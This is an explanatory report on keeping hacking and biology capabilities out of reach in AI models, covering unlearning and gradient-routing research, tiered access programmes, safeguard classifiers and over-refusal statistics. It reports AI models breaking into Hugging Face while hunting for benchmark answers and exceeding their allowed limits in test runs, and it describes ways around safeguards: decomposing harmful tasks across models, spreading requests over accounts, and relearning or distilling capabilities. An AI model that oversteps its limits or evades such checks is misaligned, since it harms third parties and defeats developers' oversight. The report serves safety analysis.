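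Unlearning also tends to damage knowledge related to its target. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) uses 2,583 pairs of texts, each pair containing a harmful and a benign use of the same concept. Kale and Harris trained models on both, then tried to make them forget only the harmful texts. With gradient ascent on a 3-billion-parameter model, the overlap between the model's output and the harmful texts fell from 0.63 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect copy, but the overlap with the benign texts also fell, from 0.67 to 0.18. Across four methods and four models, unlearning reduced harmful recall but separated the two uses poorly. A model trained only on the benign texts separated them much better.

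*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) proposes a geometric remedy for this damage. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions. Ronchetti runs harmless questions from the dual-use field through the model, such as questions about verifying a patch, and finds the directions that account for 95% of the activity. In the layers Ronchetti edits, these directions take up on average only 8% of the dimensions. The method then lets unlearning change only how the model responds to the other 92%.

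If the columns of a matrix V are the protected directions, the method multiplies every change to the weights, ΔW, by P = I − VVᵀ. For any activity h that lies within the protected directions, Ph = 0, so the change has no effect:

(ΔW · P) h = 0

The equation guarantees that unlearning won't disturb this part of the harmless activity, but not that it will remove anything dangerous. If the thief's request and the maintainer's produce nearly the same activity inside the model, the protected directions cover both, and the method preserves the dangerous ability along with the useful one.

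Ronchetti's own results vary between models, which fits this worry. In one model with 4 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, with no errors on the matching harmless questions. In another, it fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A version that edits the weights directly, without training, lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1% in one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in another.

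Ronchetti also claims better resistance to relearning. An ordinary unlearning method lost half its effect within 30 steps of fine-tuning, while the new methods held for all 100 steps of the test. But O'Brien and colleagues ran attacks a hundred times as long. Ronchetti may have made unlearning less destructive, but hasn't yet shown that the ability is gone.

### Giving dangerous knowledge a place of its own

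Gradient routing is meant to avoid both problems by controlling where the model stores what it learns during training. Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. In the Wikipedia experiment, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which let the model relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units in its feed-forward block, which does much of the remaining processing.

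When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, the program updates only the reserved part of the network, by setting the gradient to zero everywhere else. On articles that are certainly about something else, the program switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Training proceeds normally on all other articles. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

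Treating doubtful articles normally lets less biology leak into the rest of the network than one might expect, because once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject also mainly changes that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a separate experiment, in which they tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. With the reserved part switched off, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. The share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

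In tests on Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge from the model than either of two data filters did at the same general performance. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore that knowledge, as many as for the stricter filter, which had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science from the training data. SGTM needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. It is therefore most attractive where labels are poor, as they usually are in internet-scale training data.

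### GRAM: one model with removable modules

A team mostly from the firm AE Studio extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, is the cheaper approximation of separate models that they test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Each layer of the network keeps its normal feed-forward block, the core, and gains one small extra block for each sensitive subject. In the main experiments an extra block, or module, was a tenth as wide as the core. A layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

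output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

Here h is the input to the layer, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on a batch of training text determines which blocks run and which learn. The realistic experiments used the following settings.

| Batch | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, one time in five, a random module | Everything that runs |
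| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the rest of the network half the time |

Occasionally including a random module, as in the first row, trains the core to work equally well with modules on or off. The second row is a compromise, because the separation would be cleaner if the rest of the network never learned from virology, but the model would then lose whatever it learns about science in general from that material.

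The team measured this compromise on a small model trained on children's stories, using themes such as alien encounters as the sensitive subjects. Every setting that improved the model on general stories also left it better at the themes whose modules were off. As the share of sensitive batches that also updated the core rose from none to all, the score on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, and the score on those themes rose from 0.69 to 0.89.

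These scores are compute ratios. The team first trains an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and records how its loss on each subject falls with the number of training steps s. They fit a curve to the record:

L(s) = A (s + s₀)^−α

Read backwards, the curve gives the number of baseline steps that correspond to any given loss, written L⁻¹. The compute ratio of another model on the same subject is then

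CR = L⁻¹(loss of the model) ÷ L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

A score of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline. In the story experiment, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about a deadline when the module for those stories was off, meaning it predicted them as well as the baseline had after 61% of its training. A model trained on data with these stories filtered out scored 0.65.

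Loss falls fast at the start of training and slowly afterwards, so the last 39% of the steps may bring only a small improvement. A score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost 39% of an ability. With invented values of 0.1 for α and zero for s₀, for example, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss only 5% higher than the baseline's. A model that scores 0.61 can still write a passable story about a deadline, using what it learned about stories in general.

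### The test on dual-use subjects

For a more realistic test, the team trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens for each of four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which is not dangerous, stood in for specialised or proprietary code that a company might want to restrict.

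The team compared five versions of the model, one with only the core and four that each added one module. Producing the same five by filtering requires five training runs, while GRAM needs one. GRAM came close to the filtered models both in the abilities it kept and in those it removed. With the virology module on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. Turning a module partly on also raised the score for its subject without changing the score on general text.

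The fivefold reduction in training comes from replacing five filtered models with one GRAM model. A developer who wants only one harmless model gets no reduction, because one filtered training run would be enough. Covering every combination of the four subjects would take 16 filtered models, whereas GRAM's modules worked in combination even though the team had never trained them all together.

To test whether the removed knowledge would come back, the team fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a forbidden subject, about 0.5 million tokens, going over them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. The team says the test represents a limited attacker, and that anyone with much more data should expect to recover part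 of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

The team also tested a simpler method than GRAM. They trained a model on general data alone, then attached a small add-on, known as a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This did about as well as GRAM on most measures. GRAM did better when the developer wanted several subjects at once, because the adapters interfered with one another, and when labels were missing. In a 400-million-parameter model with only half the data labeled, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects (lower is better), while filtering and adapters both scored 0.85. This may be the most useful result in the paper, since no developer can label internet text perfectly.

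The team then repeated the experiment at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology and removing the other subjects. As the models grew, their scores on the removed subjects fell and their general scores held steady. According to the team, a small model mostly learns how language works, which it can pick up from any text. A large model gets more of its improvement from specialist material, so it loses more when that material is removed.

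The trend is encouraging, though it rests on a single run at each of the two largest sizes. The removed ability also seemed harder to restore by fine-tuning in larger models, but this is partly because the attacker always had the same 0.5 million tokens. That was roughly a fifth of the text on one subject in the smallest model's full training data, but only about 0.2% for the largest model. A fair test of whether size makes removal more durable would increase the attacker's data in line with model size.

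### From predicting papers to causing harm

The GRAM experiments measured how well a model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, which the team took from the categories for security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. They didn't test whether the model could find a flaw in a program. One example is a sentence defining the success rate of attacks that make an image or text classifier give the wrong label. With the cybersecurity module off, the model became much worse at predicting words like "attack" and "misclassify", but a thief can do without that vocabulary.

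The maintainer needs the model to read code, and that ability stayed in the core. The core's training data included 2.4 billion tokens of program code, 60 times as much as the cybersecurity papers. If most hacking skill comes from general programming, switching off the module would leave most of that skill in place. The developer could move more material into the module, such as bug reports, patches and debugging sessions, but the maintainer works with these every day, and a model without them would be a worse programmer. The GRAM team accepts that no method may be able to cleanly separate two capabilities that overlap this much.

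The other large gap in the evidence is model size. The models in these studies ranged from a few million parameters to 6.9 billion, and none could have carried out a serious attack even with all its knowledge intact. The trends with size are encouraging, but a larger model might work out a missing fact from related papers. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because small models reason too poorly.

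After learning to predict text, frontier models also go through long further training, much of it on programming tasks that are scored automatically. The GRAM team doesn't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. A model that practises on thousands of broken programs could plausibly rediscover attack methods that its developer had kept out of the text. Outsiders can't use evidence from the companies' own models to find out. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several frontier developers had said by 2025 that they filter their training data, but none had explained in detail what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

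Removing facts from the weights looks most promising when they had to be discovered by experiment, appear in a few recognisable documents, and are hard for an attacker to find and paste into the prompt. Some knowledge about dangerous pathogens fits that description. The case is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers have few other safeguards after release. Even for these models, filtering also deprives scientists of knowledge they need, unless the developer provides it through a module or a database. For hacking, the studies give little reason to expect that a developer could remove the dangerous ability and still have a model that is excellent at programming.

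A decisive experiment on hacking would need two models large enough to build working exploits if trained normally. Both would learn from the same general code, with the same computing budget and the same later training on programming tasks. For one model, the developer would route exploit write-ups, attack tools and demonstrations of flaws into a separate module, then remove that module. Testers would compare how well the two models write programs, repair flaws and exploit them, using only flaws that became public after training ended. They would repeat the comparison with web search switched on, and again after fine-tuning with increasingly large budgets.

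Separation in the weights would work for software if the altered model still wrote and repaired programs well but couldn't exploit flaws until an attacker had spent nearly as much as it would cost to teach the skill from scratch. If the model lost both abilities or kept both, developers would have to look for a way to separate them outside the weights.

Researchers could run the corresponding test in biology with harmless facts. They could pick a well-studied virus that infects only plants, remove every paper about it from the training data of a series of increasingly large models, and then ask the models about experiments in those papers. If the largest models correctly answered questions that the smaller ones could not, filtering would become less reliable just as models became capable enough to make it necessary.

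## Can one model be offered in a safe and an unrestricted version?

Nobody has shown how to remove a frontier model's hacking skill without also removing its programming skill. AI companies therefore keep both in the weights and limit what each customer can get the model to do. Anthropic, for example, sells one model under two names at the same price. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to customers whose identity and work it has checked.

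### One request, two products

Suppose the maintainer from the opening example looks after a small open-source library that reads image files. She gives the code to Fable 5.2 and asks it to look for flaws, which Anthropic announced in September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, that it would now allow. The model finds a place where a malformed image could overwrite memory. She then asks for a working exploit so she can decide whether to publish a fix tonight or wait for the next version.

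Classifiers check every request to the Fable models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how such a check works on a related model, Claude Opus 5. A small, inexpensive program called a probe reads the model's internal activity on each request. If the probe flags something, a second model examines both the request and the answer. Running this more expensive step only on flagged requests saves money. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an old exploit in the maintainer's test folder could trigger it even if her question were harmless.

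Fable 5.2 blocks exploit generation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications pass flagged security requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, instead of simply refusing them. The substitutes probably differ because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in biology, while Opus 5's own flagged security requests also go to Opus 4.8. Businesses that build on Fable through its API have to set up the substitution themselves.

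Substituting the older model limits a thief's uplift in the threat formula to what that model can provide. It limits the maintainer's help in the same way, because she and the thief sent the same request.

She can apply for more access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. She submits a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes her work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and one security researcher described being blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon (AppSec Santa, 2026). But individuals can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers checking whether a flaw is real and how serious it is. Exploit development requires a higher tier, open only to organisations. Mythos 5.2 will probably help her confirm the flaw, but it may not write the finished exploit, even though a penetration-testing firm could get one for the same file.

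Even Mythos is not fully unrestricted. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and several other uses in every tier, and it warns approved users that classifiers may still block work it permits. It also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but that rule doesn't catch users who hide their intent.

### From fifty partners to an application form

Anthropic began with a much cruder separation. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now. Because Anthropic had picked the defenders by hand, it didn't need a classifier to tell them from attackers.

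Choosing users by hand doesn't scale. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its programme, including providers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that an attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. But it also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, at least a thousand times as many as it had let in. To sell the capability to everyone, Anthropic would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it acknowledged that it had not built them and knew of no other developer that had.

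Less than two weeks later, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public. It seems to have managed this by accepting strong but imprecise safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that asking "What is protein?" was enough to send a user to the older model, though the question soon worked normally. Anthropic had also planned to lower the quality of answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry, it switched to visibly handing those requests to Opus 4.8. The change matters to honest users because they can't complain about a restriction or apply for an exemption if they don't know the restriction exists.

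The verification programmes gradually replaced Glasswing. On October 6 Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security work and gave Glasswing members the highest, Specialized Access, because of their existing membership. New applicants for that tier must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what they can't do with the tier below.

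Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives them access to Mythos with some safeguards adjusted for professional research and the rest left in place. The first participants had joined by September, and by November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply.

Anthropic also offers an option between the two products. Its Claude Security service uses Mythos to scan a customer's code. Help Net Security reports that large business customers can use the service without joining the verification programme. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that users get only certain outputs, such as a patch or a description of a flaw, and that the system rejects requests to carry out an attack. The maintainer could get her patch this way without open-ended access to Mythos.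 A thief who submitted the same open-source code would still learn where the flaw is, but he would have to build the exploit himself or use another model.

### OpenAI's version of the bargain

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Daybreak, has two tiers. The table sets them beside Anthropic's three.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, login with a second factor, access keys that expire within a week |
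| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 users, background checks, company-controlled devices, proof of security work |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Organisations | Up to 25 users, review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Identity check, monitoring, legal attestations |
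| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, validating exploits, security testing | Individuals and organisations | The same conditions, with extra ones for GPT-6 Cyber |

The main technical difference is that a Mythos customer who moves up gets the same weights with different safeguards, while an OpenAI customer may need a different model. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general model, but OpenAI has also trained the model itself to refuse, so in the company's own test, removing the filters hardly changed how many requests for advanced attack techniques the model completed. Customers who need such answers have to get access to Daybreak Red, which uses a separate model that OpenAI has trained further.

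OpenAI has therefore trained part of the restriction into the general model's weights. If a filter fails, an attacker still has to get past the model's refusals. But this approach requires OpenAI to train and guard a second model that complies with almost every request. Both models retain the hacking capability, and further training can remove the general model's refusals.

GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest terms. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it went first to selected Daybreak Red customers, with the rest of the tier to follow over the next weeks. By default, programs can send it requests only from approved networks, so a stolen access key won't work elsewhere. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and it limits requests that could severely harm essential services. The Vanguard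 USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, adds that the model sends OpenAI more frequent reports during high-risk work. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole.

Both companies have tightened their login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic set December 15 as the date when even Defense Access would start requiring phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived keys. Some of Anthropic's other conditions depend on the customer's word, because organisations "attest" that they run background checks and control their devices. Red Team applicants, however, must supply evidence of their work, which can be an accreditation, a credit for a published vulnerability or a redacted test report.

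When deciding whether to approve an applicant, OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large security firm can show that ability more easily than a person who maintains one image library in their spare time. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits, but they still need approval.

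A vetted customer could let others use its access, so the companies restrict that too. OpenAI's earlier terms, set out in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, barred approved users from extending their access to outside customers. OpenAI now has partner firms that use its controlled models in work for clients, according to *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. Anthropic allows a similar service after a separate approval, if the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only reviewed results. These arrangements bring the capability to companies that could never pass the checks themselves. They also mean that another organisation, the firm doing the work, has to notice when a client has lied about owning the system it wants tested.

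Monitoring requires records, and Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default. Many banks and hospitals don't want an outside company to hold such data. Anthropic is testing an arrangement in which the records stay in the customer's own cloud storage and automated monitoring runs there. The customer does any human review by default. This protects the customer's confidential data, but it also leaves the customer responsible for investigating any employee who misuses the model.

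### What the safeguards cost honest users

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across frontier models. The figures in the table, all from Anthropic, suggest that these rates have since fallen.

| Comparison | Security blocks | Biology blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch to Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | About 85% fewer |
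| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer | About 40% fewer |

If the reductions can be combined, Fable 5.2 produces about 16% as many security blocks as Fable 5 did at launch (0.4 × 0.4) and about 9% as many biology blocks (0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic took the first security figure from sessions in its programming tool, Claude Code, and the second from early testing across three products.

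Total blocks fell by about 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Security blocks fell by 60% and biology blocks by 40%, so if these were the only two kinds, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned security. Most of the blocks therefore probably affected programmers.

Some of the improvement came from a change in the rules, not from better classifiers. Fable 5 blocked searches for vulnerabilities but Fable 5.1 allowed them, so each newly permitted search reduced the number of blocks by one. Fable 5.1 still redirected penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning programs whose source code the user doesn't have. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation.

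The gains in biology went mostly to people with everyday questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology as examples. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that virology and toxicology stayed off limits after that change. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, so virologists have to apply for Mythos.

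The performance still lost to safeguards looks tiny in test scores. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap may not be a real difference, because it is far below the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that the company gave for each model on this benchmark in September. The gap was larger on a programming benchmark that month, Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

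These scores are also a poor measure of how the safeguards affect the people they restrict most. A scientist whose work rarely triggers a classifier loses almost nothing, but a software maintainer who needs an exploit can't use the newest model for that task. Anthropic publishes scores for Mythos 5.2 on its security and protein-design tests but none for Fable 5.2. Fable's scores would show how much worse the public product is at the restricted work, though they would need careful reading because an older model completes part of the work when Fable's safeguards intervene.

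### What a fall in blocks can hide

A count of blocked requests includes both honest requests that the classifier stopped by mistake and harmful requests that it stopped correctly. The count can fall because the classifier blocks fewer honest requests or because it misses more misuse, and it is hard to tell which. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful and the old classifier blocks 1,000.

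| | Old classifier | New classifier, if it is better | New classifier, if it is merely looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests blocked | 910 | 360 | 405 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 90 | 45 |
| Total blocks | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 10 | 55 |

Both new classifiers block 55% fewer requests, and honest users would be pleased with either. But the looser one misses more than five times as much misuse as before. Harmful requests are so rare that missing many more of them hardly changes the total number of blocks.

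Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. For Fable 5.1, it described its own stress tests, tests by two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security firm Gray Swan, and reported no evidence of a critical failure. These tests are better evidence than the block count because the testers were trying to get past the safeguards, but the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried. Anthropic could settle more of the question by publishing, for each version, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that got through and the share of honest requests that it blocked.

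Anthropic has also described its numbers in different ways. In August it said that biology fallbacks of all kinds had fallen by about 85%. In September it said that blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine had fallen by the same percentage. Only the second description is about mistaken blocks, and calculating that figure requires first deciding which questions were harmless.

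### Where the separation fails

A harmful project can be split into requests that are harmless when read separately. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that refused less often. The capable model solved difficult parts that looked innocent, and the weaker one did the rest, completing harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone. Those models are long out of date, but the problem remains because a filter that examines one exchange at a time can't detect the misuse when each of the capable model's answers is acceptable in itself.

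Fable 5.2's safeguards therefore also monitor usage across multiple requests. This can expose a thief who sends all the parts from one account, but it works less well if he spreads them over several accounts. No company can see what he asks another company's model or an open-weight model on his own computer.

Vetting users avoids the problem of inferring their purpose from text, but an approved employee can still turn to crime, lend an account to a friend or have a login stolen. The risk also grows as more organisations join the programme. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in, the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing would have about an 18% chance of at least one breach in a year. With 200,000 organisations, the low end of Anthropic's estimate of how many users will need access, there would be an average of 200 breaches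 a year.

Companies can limit the damage by watching for unusual behaviour. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares vetted access with the rules for banks, which must verify a new customer's identity and establish what is normal for that customer. If someone stole an account from a company that only reviews its own code, a sudden attack on a hospital's network would stand out. A thief using a penetration-testing firm's account could be harder to spot, because the firm's employees attack other people's networks as part of their normal work.

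Stolen weights would be worse than a stolen account, because Anthropic could not monitor the thief or cut off access. The two-product design offers no protection against this, since anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5.2 would also have Mythos 5.2. Selling the model widely may also increase the number of places where someone could try to steal the weights. Customers can use Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, and any company that runs a model on its own machines must keep a copy of the weights there.

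### Unauthorised use in 2026

The clearest public case of someone getting around Fable's restrictions came within days of its launch, when a report showed that a particular technique could get Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which the company had blocked out of caution, and no ability unique to Mythos. Every other model the company tested, including some of its own weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it claims stops the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure the success rate against attackers in general.

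Anthropic says that distillers, who train their own models on Claude's answers, often use thousands of fake accounts. If hacking skill comes mostly with general programming skill, distillers who copy enough of Fable's ordinary programming may also obtain some of its hacking skill without needing access to Mythos. Their models would have none of Fable's safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claims that the protections in Fable 5.2 reduced the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. This is the company's own measurement, and it may not include distillers who escaped detection.

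There is less public evidence about vetted access. *I'm Sorry Dave* says that Mythos is restricted to select companies "except for when it's not", which suggests that someone gained access without approval but doesn't establish who they were or what they used it for. To judge how well the vetting works, outsiders would need to know how many approved accounts had ended up in the wrong hands and how long the company took to notice.

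In the most serious documented case, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July while looking for solutions to a benchmark. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* reports that OpenAI was testing the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with reduced refusals. No outside attacker was involved, so an identity check would have found only OpenAI's own staff. Customers who run a model with fewer safeguards take on some of the same risk. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep such models away from sensitive systems and the open internet. It says that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for its predecessor. At the lower rate, a security team could still expect about seven of every 10,000 similar runs to exceed the limits.

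Anthropic and OpenAI can offer safer and less restricted versions of a product, but the model behind both has the dangerous capability. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The shutdown did not remove the capability from either model, and Anthropic could restore access later without retraining. As long as the capability remains, some person or institution has to control access to it, and so decides whether a maintainer can get an exploit and how hard a thief must work to get one.

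## Do access limits hold back attackers more than defenders?

A company that withholds its model's hacking skill from most customers withholds it from both thieves and software maintainers. Supporters of such limits expect that fewer people will be able to attack with the best tools, and that the defenders who do get access will have time to repair their software before everyone else catches up. In the formula for threat, fewer actors would get the uplift, and their attempts would succeed less often because they would find fewer open flaws.

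Jaya Baloo, who heads operations and security at the security company Aisle, thinks access limits do more harm than good, but she put the case for them well in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* A capable model gives unskilled people access to years of accumulated knowledge. Elite state hackers gain little because they already have the skill, so the concern is the much larger group who don't. Limits won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can make attacks harder and slow the spread of new techniques, much like export controls on advanced hardware.

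AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) calls the second benefit "preparation time", the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in the class of Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

### What defenders did with the head start

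Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the first large test of whether defenders can use a head start. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Mozilla had the clearest success. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla owns the code, employs people who know it, and can send an update straight to its users.

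Few others have shown such results. Anthropic's May update gave no repair total for the partners' 10,000 flaws, so the public can't tell how many remain unfixed. The record is better for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. The May figures below come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard text posted on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

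| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while receiving about 650 new reports a month. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, to about 4,460. Each month, maintainers patched about 3% of the average backlog. Claude had also produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, most of which people had not yet checked.

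Fixing a flaw is usually slow because of the work that comes before the patch. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that no fix exists and write a report, which a volunteer then has to find time to read. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. After those steps, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

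An outside check suggests treating all these totals with caution. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger of individual findings. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. If the same holds for the partners' software, many of the 10,000 "serious" flaws may be less serious than they sound. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which flaws matter, so he also has a commercial interest in the question. Anthropic has since lowered its November total of reports after finding many duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Its patch count may also be too low, because Anthropic thinks it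 misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

Business customers did much better with a weaker model. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service, they used the publicly sold Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these companies fixing their own code. It didn't say how severe the flaws were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the open-source count. Still, it suggests that defenders lacked people to fix flaws more than they lacked ways to find them. Wider access to Mythos Preview might therefore have done little for volunteer maintainers in those months, and the head start also did little for them.

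### The case against limits

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), argues that access limits make everyone less safe because defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers do. There are far more defenders, and they have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can check it with a model before releasing it. Baloo also argues that restricting a tool hurts defenders more, but on the grounds that they start at a disadvantage. They are always short of time, people and tools, whereas attackers don't have to worry about budgets and procurement rules.

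The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is less confident that defenders can use their numbers and computing power. In September 2026 its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, warned that attacks using AI will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. An attacker can run an AI agent in somebody else's network without caring much what it breaks. However large their resources, defenders first have to show that an automatic change won't disrupt the business, and settle the legal questions and internal policies.

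Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in comments collected by Global Security Mag, that attackers aren't so free. If their agent contacts the wrong target or leaves evidence, they may go to prison, while an engineer whose automatic firewall change causes an outage faces an internal review. The risk of prison constrains criminals whom the police can reach, but it constrains a state's own hackers much less. The NCSC warned in July that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, Futurescot reported. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* says the NCSC has also described the same models as a chance for security teams to get ahead.

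Chismon's warning only partly supports access limits. If defenders are slow because they need approval for automated repairs, a few extra months will help only those who use the time to get that approval.

Saxe also doubts that attackers would use the restricted models much even if they had access, because the companies that run them have teams that detect and block abuse. The consultancy NCC Group similarly argues that defenders can use the most capable models more easily than attackers, who have to keep their activity secret. If this is right, a company could offer the full capability to everyone and most attackers would stay away.

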